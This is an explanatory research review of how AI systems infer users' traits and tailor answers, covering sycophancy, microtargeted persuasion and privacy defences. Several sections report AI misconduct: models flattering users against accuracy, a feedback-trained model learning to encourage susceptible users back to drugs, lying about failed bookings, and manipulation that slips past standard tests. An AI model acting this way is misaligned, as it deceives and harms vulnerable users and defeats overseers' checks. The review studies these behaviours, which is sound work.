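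GPT's shift is well established, since it would remain even if every declined answer had leaned whichever way would weaken it most. The shifts for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok pass a less extreme check, but Claude's does not. Claude gave too few answers for us to tell whether it shifted them towards users' views or just answered a different mix of users.

A system that declines to answer a direct question may already have shown which way it leans. DeepSeek and Mistral usually declined to answer the abortion question, but they had already replied to four statements of the user's views, and those replies had leaned increasingly towards the user's side. DeepSeek's reply to the last statement scored an average of 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones.

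The other topics suggest that systems hold back on politics because of how their developers trained and instructed them. All six shifted their answers towards the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, and all condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics practically the same answer as everyone else. Gemma took no position in about half of its answers to sceptics. Grok's answers averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.8 for strong sceptics. Between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics took their side outright.

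Grok's answers on climate change meet the strict definition of sycophancy because they agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Whether abortion should be legal can't be judged by the same standard. But the facts about abortion don't depend on who asks, so changing position to match the user is more like flattery than like fitting advice to someone's work shifts.

Timoneda also had each user ask the system to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10. On the three topics with five identities, every system ranked the users in the right order on average. Each step from one assigned identity to the next moved the guess by 0.5 to 2.5 points, and steps of 2.5 would spread the five identities across the whole scale. The users had already stated their opinions over several messages, which made this much easier than inferring someone's politics from neutral questions, where models have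 done only modestly well. On abortion, Timoneda also tested whether the inferred politics affected answers about gun control, which the user had not raised. Only Grok's answers changed to match the inferred politics.

### Agreement and memory

Timoneda used scripts in place of real users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a system has a real person's history. For the study, 38 American students used a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each.

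The team then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Its users had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's whole conversation, or with a short profile that a model had written from that conversation.

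| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with the conversation, in percentage points | Change with the profile, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No reliable change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The profile contained less information than the conversation it came from, but it had a much larger effect on three of the models. It came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more influence than the facts about the student. If so, a company could reduce this kind of flattery by changing the instruction, without deleting anything from the profile.

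Much of the effect of the long conversations came from the amount of text rather than anything about the user. When the team replaced a student's conversation with unrelated exchanges of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Political explanations were different. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies with and without a student's history, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. The history alone made no clear difference, but ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points when the model could infer the student's politics correctly. A model can give an agreeable answer about a personal conflict without knowing anything about the person, since nearly everyone likes to hear that they were right, but it has to guess someone's politics correctly to echo them.

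### When training rewards manipulation

None of these comparisons shows a commercial system choosing answers to get something from a particular user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how training could produce that behaviour without anyone planning it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that its developer had trained to be safe, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. One model wrote about 128,000 situations for these users, and other models played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the Llama model answered a batch of users, then learned to produce more answers like those rated thumbs up and fewer like those rated thumbs down.

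In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as going back to drugs. The team made some users susceptible, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others sound advice. This policy earned the most approval, because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%.

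The model could tell the two groups apart because each user came with a background description, and the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so any consistent difference between the groups may be enough to produce it. Real chats offer much fainter clues, so a model trained on real users might not learn to separate the groups as cleanly. For instance, the emotional wording that goes with attachment anxiety is a very weak sign of how much a person trusts ChatGPT.

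Another setting is closer to an answering system. Users asked a political question, and the model inferred their opinion from its wording and sent a single reply. The model was already fairly agreeable before the extra training, and afterwards it agreed strongly with users however extreme their views were.

Williams and colleagues did not test this on real people, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. That study supports the idea that models can learn to win approval by deception, but it doesn't show them picking out susceptible people, since a model usually has no information about the person who evaluates its answers.

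The standard remedies worked poorly. In the therapy setting, the harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. In another setting, a chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. After a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them.

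Standard tests would also have missed the targeting. The model that had learned to exploit 2% of users scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training, because nothing in those tests identified a user as susceptible. To find the problem, an operator would have to compare the model's answers to different kinds of people.

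## Does knowing the reader make an answer more persuasive?

A tailored answer gives a system more influence only if it persuades the reader better than an untailored one. Researchers have tested tailored messages many times, but usually gave the persuader accurate information about people. To apply their results to a system that has to guess, we need to know how much of the benefit remains when the guess is poor.

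### What a guess is worth

Suppose an operator has two versions of an answer, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. The trait follows a bell curve, and t is the number of standard deviations a reader is above the average (negative if below). The first version moves the reader's opinion by m + b × t points and the second by m − b × t. Both move an average reader by m points. The matching effect, b, is the number of points a version gains for each standard deviation the reader is from the average in the direction that version was written for.

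An operator who picks versions at random moves opinions by m on average. One who knows everybody's trait can always send the better version, which adds b times the average distance from the mean. For a bell curve that distance is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Now suppose the operator has only an estimate that correlates with the trait at r. People whose estimate is one standard deviation above the mean have a true trait only r standard deviations above it, on average, so the benefit shrinks in the same proportion:

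gain = b × r × √(2/π)

The operator therefore captures a share of the possible benefit equal to r. GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.11 from 15 messages to a chatbot that only assisted, so the operator would get 11% of what perfect knowledge would bring. That is slightly more than the 7-point margin between right guesses (about 53.5%) and wrong ones (46.5%), because the wrong guesses are mostly about people near the average, for whom the choice of version hardly matters.

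For a characteristic with two equally common values, such as party allegiance among partisans, that margin replaces r. A system that is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% gets 20% of the benefit.

The assumption most likely to fail is that both versions work equally well on the average reader. Suppose b is 1 point and the first version is 0.4 points better for an average reader. The operator should then send the first version to everyone except people whose estimates strongly favor the second.

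| Correlation of the estimate with the trait | Gain if the versions are equally good, in points | Gain over always sending the better version, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.003 |

With the weakest estimate, the operator would switch versions for only 3 or 4 readers in 100 and gain almost nothing. The operator would gain far more by finding out which version works better across all readers.

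The formula can also fail if a mismatched message puts people off more than a matched one attracts them, or if a third version that suits nobody in particular persuades better than either. On the other hand, the formula leaves out that a question can reveal what would persuade someone without revealing any trait. A person who asks what a heat pump costs to run evidently cares about running costs, whatever their personality.

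### Adverts that match a personality

Some of the best evidence that tailored messages are more persuasive comes from real purchases. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues advertised to more than 3.7 million people on Facebook, inferring each person's personality from a single "like". Liking "Stargate", for example, suggested introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested extraversion.

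In the first experiment, women saw a beauty retailer's ad suited to either introverts or extraverts. Those whose ad matched their inferred personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, though no more likely to click. Purchases were rare, so the absolute difference was small, with about 15 purchases per 100,000 women for matching ads and about 10 for mismatched ads.

The introverts' ad sold more overall than the extraverts' ad. Based on the counts, showing it to everyone would have led to roughly 13.6 purchases per 100,000. Matching ads to personality beats that by only about 11%, and with 390 purchases in the whole experiment, the difference could be due to chance.

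The second experiment, for a crossword app, is a clearer case of one ad working better on everybody. Among people low in openness, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the low-openness ad and 0.41% after seeing the high-openness ad. Among people high in openness, the figures were 0.53% and 0.48%. The company would probably have lost nothing by sending everyone the low-openness ad.

In the third experiment, the team wrote a new ad line for a puzzle game whose likely players were mostly introverts. They replaced the company's usual promise of intense action with "a puzzle to wind down with", and installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. The two lines differ in more than their appeal to introverts, although Matz and colleagues report evidence that the new one was not simply better for everyone. In 2018, the marketing researcher Dean Eckles and colleagues objected more broadly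 that Facebook's software chooses which users in an audience see each ad, so the groups may have differed before seeing the ads.

Language models have since made it easy to write a separate message for each person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages written by GPT-3 and ChatGPT on 1,788 people whose traits they had measured with questionnaires. Of the 33 effects they tested, 20 were statistically significant. Most of these tests measured whether people preferred a message tailored to their own end of a trait over other tailored messages, and only the last study included a generic message.

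In that study, ChatGPT wrote an ad for a weekend in Rome to suit each person's most distinctive trait. People who saw their own ad first said they would spend $117 more than people who first saw a generic ad, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a few dollars to over $200. Comparing each person's answers for the two ads gave a smaller difference of $58. Personalizing an ad for a pair of trainers made no reliable difference. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to accuracy, as the formula assumes, the $117 difference would fall to about $13 for a system with r = 0.11. All these amounts are based on what people said they would spend, since nobody had to book a trip.

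In two studies from *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), people answered a questionnaire about openness and rated the persuasiveness of real political ads from Facebook on a scale from 1 to 5. Each standard deviation of mismatch in openness between person and ad lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points. When ChatGPT rewrote ads for people high or low in openness, the effect was 0.03 points, and with GPT-3 it was too small to be reliable.

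Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people in every 100,000. But they counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad crossed the middle of the scale, and a voter can find an ad persuasive without changing sides. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, adds that ratings varied far more between ads and between people than with matching. A campaign would therefore gain more from finding a better ad than from matching its existing ads to people.

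Telling people that a message has been tailored seems to offer them little protection. In 2024, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities, and this did not reliably change the effects of matching. A follow-up to the political studies gives a similar result in its title, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*.

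### GPT-4 as a debater

Ads are one-way messages, whereas *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in debates. In the study, 900 people held short online debates, each against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's survey answers on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The team told GPT-4 to use these details to choose more convincing arguments.

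When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who had no such details. This figure combines the effects of two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no personal data to some, although journalists and researchers have often cited it as evidence for personalisation. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of personalisation.

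The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%. This means that if one version of GPT-4 was more persuasive than the other in a pair of debates, the version with the personal data would be the more persuasive one about 60% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 69%. The result is consistent with either a large benefit or none. Human debaters who received the same details did no better than those who did not, so accurate information about someone is evidently not enough to make a debater more persuasive.

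### Larger experiments and smaller gains

Political scientists have made the same comparison with many more people. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a web application that inserted each person's survey answers into instructions to GPT-4, which then wrote that person a message. The University of Oxford (2024) gives the example of a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree and a 61-year-old religious conservative man who left education after high school. The two would receive very different messages about the same policy.

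In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment with 8,587 people, messages tailored to the reader moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and untailored ones by 6.20. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226), and changing the type or number of personal details used had no clear effect. By a rough calculation from their figures, the true effect of tailoring could be anywhere from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.9.

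*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with about 3,700 Americans. GPT-4 argued against their views on immigration or on teachers expressing political views in class. Every approach moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. A message that drew on a person's traits and beliefs was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

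An even larger study found a benefit too small for either of these to detect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with a language model that was trying to change their minds. The team tried three ways of using personal information:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person had written down for it, into the model's instructions.
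- They trained models on past conversations together with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine demographic and political details.
- They trained a second model to predict, from all the same information, which of several possible replies would be most persuasive.

Averaged over all three, personalisation added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Without it, the conversations moved opinions by 8.5 points, so accurate personal information made the models about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

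Tailoring was more persuasive when campaigners used data to learn which message worked on whom. For *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues showed video ads about two policies to over 23,000 Americans, then used the results to choose ads for more than 5,000 others. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing by one attribute, such as party, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad that had done best overall. Using more attributes, up to four, added no benefit.

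This is strong evidence that tailoring can work, because the competing ad was the best available. But the gain varied greatly between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign. A system that had to infer the attribute would lose much of the gain. GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats only about six times in ten from a single non-political text. Under the earlier rule for two-way characteristics, that accuracy would capture about a fifth of the benefit if the ads were equally good on average, and less if one were better.

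Tailoring to personality has worked no better in repeated everyday messages. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), Hofer, Haag and colleagues had 90 people recall five recent situations and rate GPT-4o's messages encouraging them to exercise. Giving the model their Big Five scores did not detectably improve ratings of individual messages. People who received a larger share of personality-based messages rated the messages better overall, but GPT-4o decided separately in each case whether to send anything, so those people may have differed in other ways. The study did not measure whether they exercised more.

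### When the persuader has to guess

Apart from the Facebook experiments, all the studies discussed so far gave the persuader true information, usually from questionnaires. An answering system would rarely have that, so experiments that used inferred information are a closer match to its situation.

The best known of these experiments should not be repeated. In April 2025, the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its users. Over about four months, the team had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. Some comments included invented personal histories, such as those of a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments,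 but the team did not do so, and it did not ask users for consent. The university's ethics commission had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding.

For some comments, a language model first read the user's posting history and guessed details such as age, gender, location and politics. According to a draft the team shared, users said that 18% of these personalised comments had changed their view, compared with 17% of generic AI comments and about 3% of ordinary users' comments. After the complaints, the team agreed not to publish the study, so the results remain in a draft without the full data others would need to check them. They suggest that the AI's comments were far more persuasive than the average human comment, and that knowing about the user added almost nothing.

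*Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) compared climate messages tailored to each person's predicted preferences with a single message designed for broad appeal. The researchers asked a representative sample of British adults to choose between climate messages whose components varied at random. They used these choices to build the message with the broadest appeal and to train a model to predict which components each new person would like. The broad message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%. The targeted messages outperformed it only among people who already favoured climate action.

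Support fell more among people who saw messages the model expected them to dislike than it rose among people who saw messages it expected them to like. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two experiments with donation appeals. Appeals with false personal details consistently did worse than both generic appeals and those with correct details, while appeals with correct details beat generic ones in only one experiment.

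These losses set a minimum accuracy for tailoring. If a wrong match reduces persuasion by twice as much as a right match increases it, tailoring does better than a generic message only when more than two thirds of the guesses are right. Guesses about personality at a correlation of 0.11 are much less accurate than that, so tailoring every answer would make the system less persuasive.

### Why the experiments disagree

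Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compared the tailored message with.

| Study | What the persuader knew | Compared with | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017, beauty ads | Extraversion, guessed from one "like" | Mismatched ad | 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10 |
| Matz and colleagues, 2024, trip to Rome | Personality, from a questionnaire | Generic ad | Willing to spend $117 more |
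| Salvi and colleagues | Six survey answers | GPT-4 without them | No reliable difference |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Survey answers | Generic message | No reliable difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons and demographics | Models without them | 0.43 points more |
| Sorace and colleagues | Predicted preferences | Message with the broadest appeal | Worse overall |

Comparing messages that match a person's trait with messages that mismatch it can show whether the trait affects what people like. But it exaggerates what an operator gains from knowing the trait, because no operator would choose the mismatched message on purpose. If a generic message works about halfway between the two, the comparison roughly doubles the apparent benefit.

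The studies also measured different outcomes. People may like an ad more without buying the product. In one of the 2024 experiments, matching raised people's ratings but had no reliable effect on the price they would pay. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites recent experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect what they donated.

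How much tailoring helps probably also depends on the subject. One person may want to spend a weekend in Rome for the museums and another for the nightlife, and an ad can truthfully mention whichever they prefer. Whether to change the immigration rules is the same question for everyone, and a good argument about it may work on most people. Matz and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why tailoring worked better for the trip than for the trainers. This would make tailoring more useful to sellers than to political campaigners, although nobody has tested both with the same model, comparison and outcome.

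The studies that found no effect are compatible with a true gain of 0.43 points. That gain would lie within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts's results allow, and Argyle and colleagues could not have detected it. Researchers still have few studies to pool. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) lists personalisation among the understudied questions because most experiments have used the same message for everyone.

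### Answering a person's own reasons

Knowing why somebody believes something shows a persuader which argument they need to hear, whereas knowing that they are anxious may help with the choice of tone. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested persuasion based on people's reasons for their beliefs in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Just over 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then argued with them about that evidence over three rounds.

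In one experiment, people told an AI model why they believed a conspiracy theory and then discussed it with the model. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still down by about as much two months later. The model could address each person's reasons. Someone who thought the Twin Towers must have been blown up because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel, for instance, could learn that steel loses about half its strength far below its melting point, which a general essay against conspiracy theories might never mention. However, the comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated, so the experiment shows that the conversation as a whole worked, but not how much of the effect came from knowing people's reasons.

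The first method that Hackenburg and colleagues tried comes closer to isolating the effect of those reasons, because it gave the model people's own written explanations before the conversation started, but it added less than a point. This may understate the value of knowing people's reasons, because participants in the other group could state theirs during the conversation, which isn't possible with a system that answers only once.

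Knowing a reader's objection also helps more when the answer is short. Suppose people have ten equally common objections to a policy, and each person has only one. An answer with room for three rebuttals will address a random reader's objection 30% of the time, and knowing the objection raises this to 100%. If the answer has room for all ten, knowing the objection only lets it be shorter. Tailoring may therefore add little to long answers full of facts. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, which could have made the choice of argument more important.

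People often reveal this more useful kind of knowledge in their questions. A person who asks "Isn't it true that heat pumps don't work in old houses?" has named the objection a system promoting heat pumps would need to overcome. The system can write about old houses without guessing at the person's neuroticism, income or politics. The nurse who wants the boiler fixed before the baby comes has likewise revealed a deadline and a wish to avoid a row, and a repair company's system could use both to sell an urgent visit. Many other questions include no reasons. For example, "What are the arguments for abolishing inheritance tax?" does not show which argument would appeal to the person asking.

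### From conversations to a single answer

Most of the recent experiments used conversations, in which a model can respond to objections. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message instead. Messages by OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.1 and 6.9 points, about two thirds as much as conversations with the same models. Argyle and colleagues found that a single message also changed opinions, with no clear difference between its effect and that of a six-turn conversation. The two teams used different models, countries and issues, so it is hard to tell which result better predicts the effect of an ordinary answer.

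The most persuasive strategy in the conversations, concentrating on facts and evidence, could also be used in a single answer. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use this strategy, the models were 2.29 points more persuasive than when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Across the strategies tested, each extra factual claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. All the information the models had about a person added about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims.

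A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, an experiment on elections, attributes the chatbots' persuasive effect mainly to relevant facts and evidence rather than personalisation. In the United States, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved people by about 10 points.

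An answer can persuade people even if some of its claims are false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not seem to be the reason people were persuaded, though. Another model made more inaccurate claims when told to invent information, but was no more persuasive.

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to discuss an issue they had not chosen, and many already had an opinion that they could defend. Someone who asks an AI system whether they must pay a letting agent's renewal fee has chosen the subject, wants to know the answer and may have no opposing view. They could be much easier to influence than a participant in a political experiment, whether or not the answer is tailored to them. Nobody appears to have compared tailored and generic answers to questions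 that people asked because they needed to know.

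## How much can a questioner hide?

People who want an answer without revealing much about themselves can delete details from a question, reword it, have someone else write it, or send it anonymously. Each measure affects the three sources of evidence differently.

| Measure | What the writer states | What the writer implies | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting names and places | Removes those details only | Leaves nearly all of it | Leaves it |
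| Rewriting in a neutral style | Leaves it | Leaves most of it, but may remove loaded words | Removes much of it |
| Filling in a fixed form | Limits it to what the form asks | Removes most of it | Removes it |
| Having another person or a model write the question | Leaves whatever they pass on | Leaves most of it | Replaces it with theirs |
| Mixing questions from many people | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |

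Deleting names and places would not protect the nurse with the broken boiler, whose question contains neither. Mixing different users' questions together hides which account each question came from, but leaves the evidence in the question itself.

A fixed form is the only measure in the table that puts an upper limit on how much a questioner reveals. If a tenants' advice service offers four menus with ten options each, the form can be filled in 10,000 ways, so a completed form reveals at most log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits, on average, however capable the system is. That is far below the 33 bits needed to single out one person among everyone alive, but well above the 4.3 needed to single out one of 20 colleagues. The drawback is that people can ask only what the form's designers expected.

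### Does a neutral style help?

Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to identify without changing the content or meaning. It rewrote each text twice, and Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors. These are the results for Opus 5.5, averaged over the two rewrites:

| Texts | Named correctly before rewriting | Named correctly after rewriting |
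|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting prevented about three fifths of the correct identifications for private reviews but only about a tenth for papers, probably because a paper's claims, methods and references identify its authors whatever the wording. The private reviews came from only six people, so the large drop may not be typical. Writers whom Opus 5.5 knew very well also remained easy to name. It correctly attributed 32 of their 34 stories before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The team did not run this test with Claude Fable 5.2, which had named nearly twice as many of the original Reddit commenters as Opus 5.5 had, so a determined attacker could probably identify more people than these figures suggest.

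A thorough rewrite hides more than a light one. In *The Assistant Erased You* (2026), heavy AI rewriting of blog posts lowered one attribution model's accuracy by 66.5 percentage points, while an ordinary grammar corrector lowered it by about 15. Paraphrasing can also leave much of a person's style intact. *I Am No One* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrasing reduced an attribution model's F1 from 0.66 to 0.53, while a method that first profiled each author's habits from five samples reduced it to 0.26.

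Rewriting can also limit how much a system learns from a series of messages. In *The Assistant Erased You*, attribution was almost perfect after several original messages but levelled off at about 50% with rewritten ones. It remained accurate where people's topics identified them. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) also found that rewriting had limits when they matched anonymous reviews to the reviewers' own papers. Their method ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of reviews, typically out of 414 candidates in the same field, and still worked after AI rewriting had suppressed the reviewers' style.

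One result from Desai and colleagues seems much more encouraging. A detector labelled 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer for only 1 to 4% of these. But this doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting, because the flagged reviews and the rest were different reviews by different people. AI may have supplied the opinions as well as the words, and the models may have less information about reviewers who rely on it. The models also sometimes declined to name anyone because a review looked AI-written.

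The paraphrasing test is a better guide because it compares each text with a rewrite of the same text. Paraphrasing lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy from 36% to about 25% on public reviews that the detector had not flagged as AI-written. Accuracy on the flagged reviews was much lower, at 2%, so AI wording probably only partly explains that result.

### Why deleting old posts comes too late

Deleting a writer's old posts does not affect a model that has already trained on them. During training, a model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to get better at predicting text. What it learns about a writer is spread across weights that it also uses for other things, and the model uses these weights, not the original page, when it answers. Deletion could keep the posts out of future models, but only if developers collect their data again and don't find a copy that someone else has made.

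Developers can do more than writers because they can train a model to refuse to name people. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 through the plain programming interface. Such refusals protect people from strangers who use the model, but not from the company that runs it.

### Can people tell what gives them away?

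People have to notice what a question reveals before they can rewrite it well. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this with 240 American adults. Each participant read four short invented comments and judged which of eight personal facts a language model could infer from them. Every comment revealed one fact, which participants identified 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They identified location most often (67%) and occupation least often (21%).

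The researchers then told participants which fact each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer that fact. They gave ChatGPT the same task and also tried Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information and replaces it with a placeholder or makes it more general.

| Who or what rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
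| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using general terms | 12% |

The Rescriber figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it detected any personal information. It was built to remove explicit details, so this task was harder than its intended one.

If noticing a clue and removing it were independent, people working without help would block only about 13% of inferences (0.48 × 0.28). The true figure could be higher, because people who notice a clue may also be better at removing it. People might also take more care with their own questions than with invented comments, although a real question usually contains more than one clue.

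Most unsuccessful participants changed the wording but left the clue in. In a comment that implied its writer drove a taxi, one participant changed "driving them around" to giving people rides. ChatGPT removed any mention of driving, which worked. A participant did better than ChatGPT on a comment about a ghost in a Munich palace. ChatGPT called the building "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the attacking model still identified Munich. The participant described the palace as a local ghost-story spot and the monarch as a man.

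The researchers also classified the strategies in 124 of the participants' rewrites. Paraphrasing was the most common and worked 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting details and 67% for making them more general. The researchers chose about as many successful rewrites as failed ones where they could, so these percentages help compare strategies but overstate how often each one works.

### A defence against strangers

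Software can help find the clues that people miss. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined two methods, TRACE and RPS, in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. They assume that the attacker is a stranger who copies text someone has posted and asks a language model to infer details such as the writer's age and location. The writer can change only the text, not the attacker's instructions or model.

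TRACE has one model try to infer a fact and explain each step of its reasoning. It uses a second model's attention scores to list the words that seem to matter most. A rewriting model then uses the explanation and the list to change the revealing passages, and the process repeats. On one set of invented comments, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27 or 28%, depending on which model did the rewriting. A model scored the rewrites 81 to 87 out of 100 for being readable and keeping their meaning.

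TRACE hid some facts much better than others. When Llama 2 13B was the attacker, its accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 51% to 41% for income. A place name or landmark is easy to generalise, whereas clues to income may be scattered throughout a text. Accuracy for gender fell from 79% to 53%, which is close to chance if the two genders were equally common.

RPS adds a string of characters to the end of the text, leaving the rest unchanged. It tries random changes to the string until the attacking model is likely to begin its reply with a refusal such as "I cannot". Together, the two methods reduced the attacking model's accuracy from 41–57% to below 5% on the four open models in the main tests. An attacker who guessed whenever the model refused would still be right 13 to 16% of the time.

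RPS would be of little use against the operator of an answering system. It needs the model's probabilities for each possible next word to find a suitable string, so the team could not use it on GPT-4o or Gemini. An operator could also delete the string, or use a classifier that has no way to refuse. The string might also stop the model from answering the person's question. TRACE's rewriting is easier to adapt to questions, though it was tested on comments, which don't need an answer.

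### Hiding in a crowd

A person can also send questions through an anonymising proxy, a service that forwards many people's questions without their names or internet addresses. But the wording can narrow down who sent a question. If a proxy has 1,000 users and one in 50 is a nurse, a question that includes "I'm a nurse" could have come from about 20 people.

Pham and colleagues, who found that an AI company could still match some of these conversations to known users, also tested whether changing the text would prevent this. They assumed that the proxy was trustworthy. Rewriting every message in the same formal style made little difference, and neither did replacing names with placeholders while removing emoji and catchphrases. Adding text designed to mislead the attacker's software about a conversation's topic also did not meaningfully reduce how many users it identified.

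The company could also group anonymous conversations by author without knowing who wrote them. On a version of F1, its groupings scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for random grouping. A proxy can therefore hide someone's name and still let the company build a partial profile of them.

Other schemes hide the real question among false ones. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) mixes real questions with dummies. *SharedRequest* (2026) sends versions with different personal details, so the nurse's question might also arrive as a teacher's and a builder's. It reduces the cost of the extra answers by sharing them among many users. Its privacy protection works only if the service that supplies the false versions does not collude with the AI company. Users also have to decide which details are private and supply alternatives, but the participants in *Beyond PII* were poor at recognising revealing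 details.

### One question, three rewrites

The nurse's question shows what each stricter rewrite costs. The original was:

> I'm a nurse on nights. Why has my landlord stopped answering my texts about the boiler, and how do I get him to sort it before the baby comes without having a row?

Here are three rewrites:

> 1. I am a nurse and I work nights. My landlord has stopped replying to my messages about the boiler. How can I get it repaired without an argument before the baby is born?
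> 2. My landlord is not replying to messages about a broken boiler. How can I get it repaired quickly?
> 3. What duties do landlords have to repair heating, and how can tenants enforce them?

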